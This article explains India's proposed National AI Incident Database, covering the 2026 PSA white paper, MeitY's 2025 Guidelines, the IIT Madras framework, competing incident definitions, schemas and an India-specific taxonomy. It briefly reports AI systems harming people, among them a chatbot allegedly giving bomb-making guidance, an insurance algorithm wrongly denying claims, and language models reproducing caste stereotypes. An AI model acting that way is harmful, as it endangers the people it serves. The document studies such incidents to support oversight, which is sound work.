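# India's proposed National AI Incident Database

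## The proposal and the documents it grew from

India's proposed National AI Incident Database would be a central record of cases in which artificial intelligence systems cause harm in the country. The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), the Indian government's chief adviser on science and technology, proposed it in a white paper published on 23 January 2026, "Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework". The database is one of many proposals in the paper. The recommendation is not binding, although some journalists have written as if the government had already decided to build the database.

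The white paper contains little on the database's design, which two slightly older documents cover. A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, and two researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras published a discussion paper in October 2025. The three documents differ on some points, so it matters which one a given feature comes from.

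### What an incident database is for

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Indian documents mostly borrow this definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy. An incident database collects written accounts of such events and sorts them into categories so that people can search, count and compare them. The best-known example is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. Its examples of incidents include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm setting off a flash crash, and a facial recognition system leading police to arrest an innocent person. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's founder, traces the idea of collecting incidents to aviation and nuclear power, industries that systematically record their own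 failures to become safer.

Suppose one vendor sells the same face-matching tool to a pension office, a food-ration scheme and a bank, and the tool often fails on elderly people. A pensioner complains to the district office, a ration holder to the state food department, and a bank customer to the bank. Each office sees one odd failure and corrects it by hand. Without a shared record, nobody compares the complaints or learns that they have a common cause, and the vendor goes on selling the tool.

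Indian policymakers have another reason to want the data. In MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the drafting committee argued that the country needs its own framework for assessing AI risk, which should be based on evidence of harm in India. The committee wanted to know what kinds of harm AI is causing, how AI contributes to them, when they tend to happen and why. It also concluded that India does not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". That conclusion depends on the quality of the assessment, and in 2025 the government had no systematic count of AI harms to base one on. The database would supply evidence that could later confirm or overturn the committee's conclusion.

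### What the white paper recommends

The details of the white paper given here come from press reports and the official statement on its release. The fullest account of the database is an article by the Indian business site Inc42, which appears in full as Askwiki's *Top Scientific Advisor Urges Govt To Build A National AI Risk Registry*. The database would record safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and misuse of AI. Public bodies, private companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports. Through it, officials would monitor AI systems after their release and use what they learn to sort risks, spot trends, direct audits and adjust technical and legal controls. The PSA's office names the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an existing international tracker, as a model, and wants global practice adapted to India's sectors and institutions.

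IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* relays an official statement describing the PSA's white papers as "explanatory knowledge documents" meant to support discussion of policy. This one creates no duty for any company or ministry to report anything. It is the second in a series on priorities for India's AI sector, after a December 2025 paper on access to data and computing power. The recommendation does come from an office close to the top of government. Carnegie India (2024) describes the PSA's office as a body that advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet, and reports that the government had asked it to consult ministries and give "strategic guidance" on AI regulation.

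The general approach of the white paper also shapes what kind of database would result. The PSA's office advises against a standalone AI law for now and would rather close gaps with sector guidelines and targeted amendments. As Independent Directors Databank (2026) summarises the starting point, India already governs AI through several layers of rules:

- general statutes, among them the Information Technology Act, the criminal code of 2023 and the data protection act of the same year;
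- rules from sector regulators in banking, securities and medical research;
- voluntary standards, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI systems.

The office argues that "command-and-control" law alone comes too late because AI systems adapt, scale quickly and cross borders. Bansal (2026) writes in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* that, on this view, governance "must operate inside AI systems themselves".

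In this approach, called "techno-legal", engineers build a legal requirement into the design of a system so that the system enforces it. The committee behind the Guidelines gives the example of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. Data protection law requires consent before an organisation shares a person's data. Under DEPA, data move between institutions only with a consent token, a digital record of what the person has agreed to. A lender without the token does not get the bank records, so nobody has to check afterwards whether it asked for consent.

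The committee also considered using a version of DEPA for the data on which developers train AI models, and it acknowledged two drawbacks. Privacy-protecting techniques can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks, and control over the training data does little to govern what a model does once people are using it. The second drawback partly explains why a document about built-in controls also recommends an incident database. Built-in controls stop the failures their designers foresaw, and the designers would learn about other failures through reports from the field. Inc42's account lists "evidence-based refinement of technical and legal controls" among the uses of the database. The built-in controls may also help people investigate incidents, since investigators will need a log of what the system did. The law firm summary AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening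 AI Governance”* counts audit trails among the foundations of the approach.

The white paper's legal premise has weakened since January 2026. On 11 June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for a new AI-specific law, as reported by IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. On 9 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation. As late as December 2025, according to IAPP, the ministry had preferred to rely on existing statutes as far as possible. ThePrint reported that Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the Guidelines, co-wrote a paper that used the Consumer Protection Act to test whether existing law is enough and found gaps. These developments don't count against an incident database, but the government could end up giving it a statutory basis, which the PSA's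 office did not assume.

### The Indian bodies involved

The plans for the database divide the work among a number of institutions, some of which existed only as proposals when the Guidelines appeared.

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| MeitY | The lead ministry for AI |
| IndiaAI Mission | The government's programme for AI computing power, data, skills and safety, under MeitY |
| CERT-In | The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which receives reports of cyber incidents |
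| AI Governance Group (AIGG) | A proposed inter-ministry body for AI policy, with the PSA as chair |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) | A proposed expert committee under MeitY that would advise the AI Governance Group |
| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | An institute under the IndiaAI Mission, meant to test AI systems and advise on their safety |
| Sector regulators | Regulators for one industry each, such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banking, SEBI for securities and TRAI for telecoms |
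| Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | The technical arm of the telecoms department, which writes standards |
| NITI Aayog | The government's policy think tank |
| Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) | The research centre at IIT Madras that produced the discussion paper on incident reporting |

### From the 2023 subcommittee to the Guidelines

NITI Aayog made a similar recommendation in 2021, before the PSA's white paper and the documents just preceding it, according to a Hindustan Times article that SFIT Library (2025) reproduces. The line of documents that led to the present proposal began two years later. According to Independent Directors Databank (2025), the PSA formed an advisory group on AI governance in late 2023, and a subcommittee dating from 9 November 2023 took on drafting recommendations. Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, led the subcommittee. His centre also had a seat on the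 parent group, according to CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*.

MeitY published the subcommittee's report for public comment in January 2025. The report proposed a new Technical Secretariat inside MeitY that would "establish, house, and operate an AI incident database", as quoted by Storyboard18. It called the database a "repository of problems experienced in the real world" that should help people avoid "repeated bad outcomes". Both phrases also appear in the AI Incident Database's description of itself, so the drafters evidently consulted it. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue, but the subcommittee wanted organisations to report their own incidents confidentially. Reporting would be mandatory for public bodies from the start and voluntary for private ones, and the focus would be on reducing harm, "not fault finding".

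The consultation was originally due to close on 27 January 2025 but closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. In its published comment on the report, the Internet Governance Project (2025) pointed out that many organisations around the world already maintain AI incident databases. This is a fair objection to building another database of press stories, but a weaker one to confidential self-reporting, since an Indian hospital or ministry is unlikely to report its own failures to a foreign website.

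In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee to review the submissions and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it. Its members included two others from the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT, as well as Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the IndiaAI Mission. Another member, Avinash Agarwal of the telecoms department, had been publishing research on AI incident reporting with Manisha Nene. In September 2025, while the committee was at work, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) drew attention to AI failures that neither cybersecurity nor data protection rules cover.

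Ravindran was meanwhile finishing a study of his own, which CeRAI released as a discussion paper in October 2025 at a conclave where, according to IIT Madras, Singh gave the keynote address. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) is much more detailed than any government document. It follows an incident from detection through reporting, assessment, publication and response to resolution, and includes a reporting form and draft taxonomies of risk and harm. It notes that AI incidents have no equivalent of CERT-In and proposes that an independent ombudsman run a federated database, a central system that can query separate local databases in a common format. Some reports would be compulsory, including those from developers and deployers of high-risk public systems. Others would come from citizens, voluntary disclosure, or automated searches of news and court documents.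 Parts of this resemble a March 2024 proposal by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that US policymakers set up a "federated hybrid reporting framework", with an independent body receiving reports and some reports mandatory.

The PSA, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). He also wrote the preface. About a page of the document covers incident reporting, and it clearly draws on the IIT Madras paper. The committee cites the paper in its endnotes as "publication awaited", next to a 2024 article by Agarwal and Nene, so two of its members were in effect drawing on their own research. The Guidelines share the paper's central design, a national database that can "query and collect data from smaller, local databases in a federated manner".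 Sector regulators or other authorised bodies could keep the local databases as long as they follow a standard schema, a fixed list of fields required in every record.

The Guidelines omit the ombudsman, the Technical Secretariat proposed in January 2025, and the obligation on public bodies to report. Instead, organisations "should be encouraged" to report incidents, without the threat of penalties. Ravindran had a leading part in all three texts, so at least one person on the committee knew of the stricter ideas. The Guidelines do not explain the change, but it fits with the rest of the document, in which the committee prefers voluntary measures at first and leaves open making some of them compulsory as the industry matures.

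One part of the plan moved ahead before the white paper came out, when the Telecommunication Engineering Centre released a technical standard in December 2025 on how organisations should record failures and harms from AI systems (Bansal, 2025, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*). This gave the telecom sector a common format for AI incident records while the national database was still a proposal.

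### What the white paper added

The Guidelines already contained most of what the PSA's office recommended in January 2026, including the AI Governance Group, the expert committee under MeitY, the techno-legal approach and the preference for existing law over a new statute. Inc42 lists the formation of an AI Safety Institute among the white paper's proposals, although the Guidelines had described the institute as "recently established" two months earlier. The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence of broad support than it looks, because both came from the same circle of officials and advisers. The PSA's advisory group started the process in 2023, Sood introduced the Guidelines, and he would chair the new governance group.

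The PSA's office adds researchers and civil society organisations to the Guidelines' list of those invited to report, which already included public and private organisations, regulators and individuals. This could matter because outsiders are often the ones who document bias in a system that its operator believes is working well. The office also gives the OECD's monitor a larger role, pointing to it as something to learn from, whereas the committee had taken a definition of "AI incident" from the OECD. In its passages on deepfakes, the office asks for coordinated incident reporting across online platforms, usage logs and the detection of repeat offenders. These measures are closer to policing than anything in the Guidelines' plan for the database.

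The white paper's most consequential addition is probably in its list of uses for the reports. In the Guidelines, reports feed an analysis of threats that helps policymakers see patterns of harm and strengthen oversight. The white paper's list, as Inc42 gives it, includes "data-driven audits and targeted regulatory interventions". If these can target the organisation that filed the report, the Guidelines' promise of reporting without the threat of penalties becomes hard to keep. A bank that had just discovered a bias in its lending model would want this settled before it told anyone. The government could separate reporting from enforcement, for instance by letting regulators act on patterns across many reports but never on a single confidential one.

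## What the database would record

### Four kinds of entry

The PSA's office wants the database to record safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and misuse of AI. KNN India, a news service for small businesses, introduces the list with "such as", so it may not be exhaustive. Press accounts of the white paper do not define the four terms, but the Indian examples below, some of them invented, make the differences fairly clear.

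A safety failure is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes government plans to collect such cases from telecoms, power and energy, including system failures and unexpected results. In a hypothetical case, network software mistakes a festival crowd's phone traffic for a fault and switches off the masts serving the area, so nobody there can call an ambulance.

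For biased outcomes, Raju and Ravindran give the example of facial recognition that checks the identity of elderly pensioners in rural areas. According to Askwiki, the PSA's office warns that Western benchmarks do not reflect India's languages, accents and skin tones, so a product that passes its tests abroad could still fail for many Indians.

A security breach can expose the data behind an AI system or corrupt the system itself. Raju and Ravindran list several methods, including "model inversion", in which an attacker queries a model repeatedly to reconstruct its training data. Someone might use it on an Indian lender's credit model to recover borrowers' incomes.

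The AI Incident Database's *General public of India* page lists a case of alleged misuse, dated 10 November 2025. A suspect in the fatal Red Fort bombing in Delhi allegedly sought and received bomb-making guidance from ChatGPT. The allegation comes from press reports that cite India's National Investigation Agency. A government database would need to mark entries like this one as alleged, since a record could otherwise prejudice a trial.

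Misuse might well make up a large part of the database. *Key Findings*, a small personal project covering 282 AI-related incidents in India between 2021 and 2026, describes deepfakes as the dominant tool of misuse from 2022–23. Such a collection is weak evidence of how common each harm is, but its finding on deepfakes fits the attention that the Guidelines and the white paper both give them.

The four kinds overlap, because "biased outcome" describes a result, "security breach" an event and "misuse" somebody's intention. If thieves steal recordings from an AI company and use them to clone its customers' voices, the case is both a breach and misuse. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework from Ashoka University, would also count many cases of misuse as safety failures. Under its rule of thumb, a risk belongs to AI safety if a new version of the system could conceivably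 reduce it. A malicious deepfake passes this test because the developer could have built in better guardrails. An autonomous weapon that kills its intended target fails it because the weapon works as designed. The rule works better for a hosted service, which its developer can update for everyone at once, than for a downloaded model, because a fraudster can keep using the old version. The simplest solution is to let one record carry several labels.

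The Guidelines divide AI risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Systemic risks, which include market concentration and geopolitical instability, have no obvious place among the white paper's four kinds of entry. They build up over years and may never produce a reportable event, so an incident database is a poor tool for tracking them, whatever categories it uses.

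### Four definitions of an incident

Before officials can sort a report, they have to decide whether it describes an AI incident. They have at least four definitions to choose from, two of which are in the same document.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definition after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

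- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Under the notes to the definition, "use" includes deliberate misuse. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and damage to a person's reputation counts as harm to rights. The harm must actually have happened.

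MeitY's committee shortens this definition in the body of the Guidelines. The shorter version still lists development, use and malfunction as possible causes. It keeps most of the harms but leaves out breaches of laws that protect labour and intellectual property. It also omits the OECD's notes, so readers have to infer that "use" covers misuse.

The glossary of the Guidelines defines an AI incident differently, as an event in which an AI system "malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes, or behaves unpredictably", thereby "potentially causing harm or violating legal rights". This is narrower than the OECD's definition because something must have gone wrong with the system, but broader because no one needs to have been harmed.

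The IIT Madras paper defines an AI incident in its glossary and again, at greater length, in its main text. In the longer definition, Raju and Ravindran ask what event set off the incident, which AI component was at fault and which principle of responsible AI was violated. Components include training data, memory chips, cloud storage and users. The list of harms grows to nine, with separate entries for financial loss, damage to reputation, threats to national security and violations of constitutional rights, including the right to public assistance in certain cases.

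The ninth entry on that list covers "AI-enabled harms or cyber incidents", with malfunctions, failures, unforeseen behaviour, deepfakes and misinformation as examples. These are mostly events that can lead to harm, rather than harms themselves. On a literal reading, a malfunction that hurts nobody is an incident, because the malfunction itself counts as the harm. Raju and Ravindran probably did not intend this, since they define near misses separately.

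### Five test cases

The differences matter most for cases near the edge. The table applies each definition literally to five examples.

| Case | OECD | Guidelines, body | Guidelines, glossary | IIT Madras paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud in which the AI worked as the fraudster intended | Incident | Incident | Doubtful, as nothing malfunctioned | Incident |
| Wrongful denial of welfare | Incident | Incident, if the denial violates human rights or counts as damage to property | Incident, if the denial was unintended | Incident |
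| Near miss caused by an AI error | Hazard | Not an incident | Incident | Near miss, though the ninth entry could make it an incident |
| False medical advice from a chatbot | Incident if it harms someone, otherwise a hazard | Incident only if it harms someone | Incident either way | Incident if it harms someone, and arguably even if not |
| Data leak from an AI company's ordinary server | Doubtful, as no AI system caused it | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not an incident | Probably an incident |

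In the deepfake case, a fraudster clones a company director's voice and talks an accountant into transferring money. The cloning tool does exactly what its user asks. Calling the outcome "unintended" because the developer did not intend it would stretch the glossary definition a long way. The committee can hardly have wanted to leave such cases out, since it puts malicious use first in its list of risks and wants the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks. The glossary entry therefore looks like a drafting slip. It could still matter, because an official or company lawyer who wants to know what the government means by "AI incident" will naturally turn to the glossary.

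Raju and Ravindran cite a documented case of wrongful denials in the United States. nH Predict, an algorithm used to manage insurance claims, denied elderly patients' claims and overrode their doctors' recommendations, and many went without necessary care. Raju and Ravindran argue that a case like this calls for a rapid and mandatory response, such as restricting the algorithm and reimbursing the patients. An Indian pension or food ration could be denied in the same way, and all four definitions would probably cover the denial if the software had made a mistake. But suppose a department deliberately sets its software to reject doubtful applications, and the software rejects thousands of eligible people. Those refusals are at least partly intended, so the department could use the glossary definition to argue that it has nothing to report.

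The definitions differ most on near misses. Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a pharmacist notices before the patient takes it. This is an incident under the glossary definition but not under the one in the body of the same document. The OECD calls it a hazard. *Askwiki*'s account of the white paper describes a database of "AI-related risks and incidents", which suggests that the PSA's office wants to record near misses, but "risks" could mean something much more general.

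A definition of an incident can also be too broad, as chatbots show. Language models routinely produce fluent false statements, and a false statement about medicine could harm anyone who believes it. If every such answer were an incident, as the glossary definition implies, a single hospital chatbot could generate more records than the rest of the health system. The OECD's approach is more workable. It counts a case as an incident if a patient stops taking insulin on a chatbot's advice and falls ill, and as a hazard if the same advice is caught in testing. Officials could ask for less detail about hazards.

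Whether the data leak counts as an AI incident depends on what counts as an AI system. If an AI start-up leaves its customer list on an unprotected server, the cause is ordinary carelessness, unrelated to the company's AI. Raju and Ravindran include storage and cloud platforms among AI components, so their definition would probably still cover the leak. If a chatbot repeats one customer's records to another, the AI system itself has exposed the data, and all four definitions would apply. A sensible rule would be to record only leaks like the chatbot's and leave the rest to the agencies that already handle data breaches.

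Experts also disagree about what the OECD's definition covers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, criticise the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, for including events that they do not consider incidents. One is smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. Another is a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained their models, which Agarwal and Nene say may not fit the OECD's definition. They are probably wrong about copyright, since Perset and Aranda give training on proprietary information as an example of how development can cause harm before a system is in wide use. They have a better case on smog, but Raju and Ravindran include pollution, electronic waste and excessive water use in their list of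 harms. The committee drew on work by both groups of Indian researchers, who would disagree about whether the smog counts as an incident.

### Hazards, serious incidents and disasters

Much of this disagreement would disappear if the database had more than one class of event. The OECD defines classes of increasing severity. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what counts as serious, and they note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. This is useful for welfare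 systems, where a missed payment looks minor unless it is repeated ten thousand times.

Raju and Ravindran adopt the same ladder with some changes. Most noticeably, they replace "human rights" with "constitutionally guaranteed sovereign rights" in the clause on rights. The phrase mixes the rights of citizens with the powers of the state, and their list of harms also includes damage to the "rights of the governments". A database built on this wording could file a citizen's lost pension and an embarrassment to a ministry under the same heading. The government would do better to record harms to citizens separately from harms to the state.

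Their severity scale also needs work. It has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, with numbers only for physical harm. An incident that kills between 1 and 99 people is severe, one that kills between 100 and a million is catastrophic, and one that kills more than a million is an AI disaster. This conflicts with their glossary, which defines a disaster as an event that a community may be unable to cope with. A failure that killed 50,000 people in one city would surely meet that definition, but the scale would class it only as catastrophic.

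More importantly for India, the scale has no thresholds for lost benefits, discrimination or financial harm. Raju and Ravindran say someone should develop them. Until then, analysts have a rule for an event that kills a million people but none for the far more likely report that a hundred pensions have stopped.

Raju and Ravindran also include the "veracity" of a report among the factors that determine severity, although they want analysts to set priorities regardless of the available evidence. The strength of the evidence for an event doesn't determine how bad it was. A villager with no documents may be reporting something terrible. Separate fields for severity and confidence would solve this problem.

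Every reporting system has to decide whether to collect near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization" among seven basic features of such systems, and draws lessons on near misses from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. The argument for collecting them is that they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents do, before anyone gets hurt. However, the number of reports is a concern for an office that has not yet hired any analysts. A reasonable compromise would be to accept near misses under their own label and ask for only a few details.

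### What a record would contain

Officials need to store accepted reports in a form they can search and compare. The Guidelines require a standard schema but do not list its fields. Three existing designs could supply them.

The OECD's design is the most general. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. It kept those that appeared in at least three of the sources and added some that supplied essential details, for a total of 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and what happened. The rest include the economic sector, the people affected, the data, the model and the task it was performing.

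India had some input into this framework. Perset and colleagues thank Abhishek Singh, who later sat on the Guidelines committee, among the experts who contributed. Raju and Ravindran complain that the framework does not capture technical details about a system's design and purpose. This is only partly fair, because the data, the model and the task each have their own section. But the framework is a minimum, and Perset and colleagues suggest that countries may want extra guidelines for collecting information on causes and mitigation from those with privileged access.

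Raju and Ravindran's form has three parts. In the first, reporters say who they are, whether they wish to stay anonymous, and whether they are the affected person, someone acting for that person, or the organisation responsible. The second covers the incident's title and description, the name of the AI system, its developer and deployer, who was harmed, the type of harm, and where it happened. A status field marks the event as ongoing, ended or a near miss, so hazards don't need a separate procedure. Companies and other expert reporters also fill in the third part, which is technical and covers the model and its version, the component at fault, how they detected the problem, and what they did about it.

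The form has gaps that a government version would have to fix. It makes the title, sector and region compulsory, but not the description or the type of harm, which are mandatory under the OECD framework. It has no field for the date of the incident. It requires images or videos when the press has not covered the event, although Raju and Ravindran say elsewhere that people reporting incidents should not need verifiable evidence. The options under "AI System Type" are ways of detecting an incident, apparently copied from the next question.

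After an analyst has checked the report, the database produces an "AI Incident Note" with 21 fields. The note adds the missing date, a severity rating, a risk category and an identifier for the organisation responsible. That organisation then returns a "response note" with the cause, if it has found one, the number of people affected, the cost and the remedy. The organisation responsible therefore supplies the information most useful for preventing a repeat, though it also has the most reason to be vague.

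Raju and Ravindran offer separate taxonomies of risk and harm for sorting the records. The risk taxonomy classifies how things go wrong, for instance through unequal performance across groups, leaks of personal data or a lack of robustness. The harm taxonomy classifies the consequences. It has nearly seventy entries in nine groups, from bodily injury to lost livelihoods and electoral interference, and separates tangible harms, which an observer can verify, from intangible ones such as anxiety or loss of dignity. Analysts need both taxonomies because the same problem can cause different harms. Poor face matching might deprive one person of a pension and lead to the wrongful arrest of another, and a database that recorded only the harms would not show that the two cases had the same cause.

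Deliberate misuse again fits badly into the risk taxonomy, because none of the six main groups covers malicious use or misinformation. A deepfake fraud has no natural place there, although it would fit in a separate list of AI cyber incidents, which has entries for impersonation, financial fraud and identity theft. Raju and Ravindran took much of their taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the repository also classifies risks by cause, including whether anyone intended the harm. If the database also recorded intent, it could separate fraud from malfunction in every category, and the argument over the glossary definition would matter much less.

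The third design is narrower and further along. Agarwal and Nene compared the fields in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository and found them incompatible. They proposed a schema of 30 fields, four of which hold the submitter's details and are not public. Six fields were in neither existing database: the version of the application, the severity and causes of the incident, and separate entries for harm to property, to mental health and to human rights. The version number would help investigators trace a fault that appears in version 3 of a product but not in version 2, and help other customers tell whether they might be affected.

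Agarwal and Nene also drew up a taxonomy for critical digital infrastructure, with categories for the type of incident, the system affected, its severity, the cause and the harm. A misconfigured AI tool that brings down base stations across a region would be a "network disruption" in an "edge/access network", of moderate severity, caused by "AI misconfiguration". This level of detail suits telecoms and power companies well but is no use to a pension office. However, they argue in their later paper on telecoms law that existing repositories are too general for any particular sector. The obvious solution is a short set of fields that everyone fills in, with extra fields for each sector.

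In May 2025, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) consulted the public on a draft "schema and taxonomy" for an AI incident database in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. It released the standard seven months later. Agarwal was at TEC when he and Nene wrote the paper, which is probably the origin of the standard. The paper's 30 fields are a research proposal, however, and the official version may not match them exactly.

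### A sample record

The record below describes an invented case at a rural pension office. It combines fields from the IIT Madras form and its two follow-up notes with Agarwal and Nene's schema.

| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Face-matching app stops pensions of elderly residents | All three IIT Madras documents; Agarwal and Nene |
| Reporter | Local charity, acting for the pensioners | IIT Madras form |
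| Description | After an update, the app rejected 43 of 210 pensioners. Staff checked their papers and confirmed the identity of all 43. | IIT Madras form; Agarwal and Nene |
| Date | 1 September 2026 | IIT Madras incident note; Agarwal and Nene |
| Status | Occurred | IIT Madras form |
| Sector and place | Welfare; one district in Rajasthan | IIT Madras form; Agarwal and Nene |
| System and version | Face-matching app, version 2.4 | IIT Madras form; Agarwal and Nene |
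| Deployer | State welfare department | IIT Madras form; Agarwal and Nene |
| Developer | Private software vendor | IIT Madras form; Agarwal and Nene |
| People affected | 43 pensioners, all over 70 | IIT Madras form; Agarwal and Nene |
| Harm | Loss of benefits; discrimination by age | IIT Madras form |
| Risk category | Unequal performance across groups | IIT Madras incident note |
| Severity | Left to the analyst, as no threshold exists for lost benefits | IIT Madras incident note; Agarwal and Nene |
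| Evidence | Photographs of the error screen; office log | IIT Madras form |
| Cause | Too few elderly faces in the data for the update | IIT Madras response note; Agarwal and Nene |
| Remedy | Department restored version 2.3 and paid the arrears | IIT Madras form and response note |

The charity could supply about half of this. It would know who lost money and when, but probably not the version number, and certainly not the make-up of the training data. The department or its vendor would have to supply those. Without the figure of 210, nobody could tell whether 43 rejections were many or few, but none of the Indian schemas has a field for the total number of people the system handled. That field would be easy to add, at least for deployers that keep logs.

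The case might not reach the database. The Guidelines committee wants organisations to run their own grievance systems for people harmed by AI, separate from the incident database. A pensioner who complains to the welfare department would be using its grievance system. The database would record the case only if the department passed the complaint on or someone else, such as the charity, also filed a report.

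### What an Indian taxonomy would add

The PSA's office expects the database to provide an "India-specific risk taxonomy", among other things, according to *Askwiki*. Aggarwal and colleagues, who make the fullest case for one, argue that existing taxonomies suffer from "contextual blindness" because researchers mostly developed them for Western companies and consumers. In India, AI often operates in public services, among people who have little formal education and between them speak dozens of languages. Software that gives food, money or land rights to the wrong people is a more pressing risk there than self-driving cars, a typical worry in Western frameworks.

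Caste is the clearest omission. Raju and Ravindran's entry on discrimination lists race, ethnicity, age, gender, sexual preference, religion, national origin, marital status, disability and language, followed by "other protected groups". An analyst could record caste under "other", but then nobody could count the cases without rereading every record. There is good reason to expect such cases. Aggarwal and colleagues cite DECASTE, a 2025 study which found that large language models reproduce caste stereotypes across social, economic, educational and political topics. The study tested models, so it does not show how often they have caused someone to lose a job or be refused a loan. The database could help to measure this, but only if caste has its own category.

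Recording caste, however, raises a privacy problem. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that many Indians use initials in place of a surname so that strangers cannot tell their caste. A government file that listed each complainant's caste would undo that protection. But removing caste from a system's data does not make the system fair. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite research on lending models that reinforced gender gaps even after developers had removed gender from the data, because other details served as a proxy for it. A surname or a village could be a similar proxy for caste. One option is to record the affected group at the level of the incident ("applicants from Scheduled Castes rejected more often") and leave individuals' caste out of the file.

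Language raises fewer privacy problems. Raju and Ravindran already treat it as a ground of discrimination, but their form has no field for the language people were using when the system failed. If a health chatbot gives sound advice in English and dangerous advice in Odia, investigators who see only "false medical advice" in the record will look for a general fault that isn't there. For voice systems, the field could also include dialect or accent.

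For welfare exclusion, the IIT Madras taxonomy has the opposite problem of too many categories. The 43 pensioners could come under "benefits/entitlements loss", "loss of social rights and access to public services" or "public service delivery deterioration". Two careful analysts might choose differently, so the total for each category would depend on who classified the cases. The taxonomy needs a rule for choosing, or a single heading for exclusion from public services, with subdivisions for the kind of benefit and the reason for the refusal.

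Some of what Aggarwal and colleagues want to track would be difficult to record as an incident. They count missed benefits as a risk, for example when a farming app helps large landowners but poor connectivity keeps smallholders from using it. They would also track dependence on foreign suppliers for identity and payment systems. Both are legitimate concerns for policymakers, but neither has a date, a malfunction or an identifiable victim. Their project is a database of risks, meaning things that could go wrong, and its first version covers only education and lending. It could supply categories to a separate incident database.

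The database should also record where a flaw originated. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, an article on the white paper's findings, reports a warning that bias and privacy violations can become permanent once they enter a model through its training data, and then spread into healthcare, finance and welfare. If that is right, the most valuable entry in the pensioners' record may be the name of the dataset or base model behind the app, because it would help investigators find other products with the same fault. Raju and Ravindran ask for details of models and training data, but only from expert reporters.

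Each of these additions makes the form longer. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that expensive compliance could stifle the start-ups and public agencies doing the most good, and paperwork could do the same. A clerk in a district office will not fill in thirty fields, let alone choose among seventy harms. The clerk could instead give five or six facts in plain words, including the language and the benefit concerned, and trained analysts could classify the incident.

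## Who would report, and whether reporting would be compulsory

Between them, the white paper and the Guidelines invite reports from public bodies, private companies, researchers, civil society organisations, individuals and sector regulators, but oblige none of them to report. A short form therefore helps only if these groups choose to fill it in. They know different things about AI failures, and some have strong reasons not to report them.

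### What each group knows and risks

A government department that runs an AI system knows how many people the system turned away and how many of them came back with their papers to complain. The department is therefore the best source on failures in welfare, but it is probably also the least willing to report them. A report could lead to bad press, questions in the legislature and court petitions from people the system refused, while the official who files it gains nothing. An order from above would do more to overcome this reluctance than a promise of confidentiality, which may be why the January 2025 subcommittee wanted to start with compulsory reports from public bodies. Raju and Ravindran propose a registry, "Public Sector AI Watch", of the AI applications that government uses to serve or police the public. The registry would also show which departments use AI, so people could notice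 if one of them never reported an incident.

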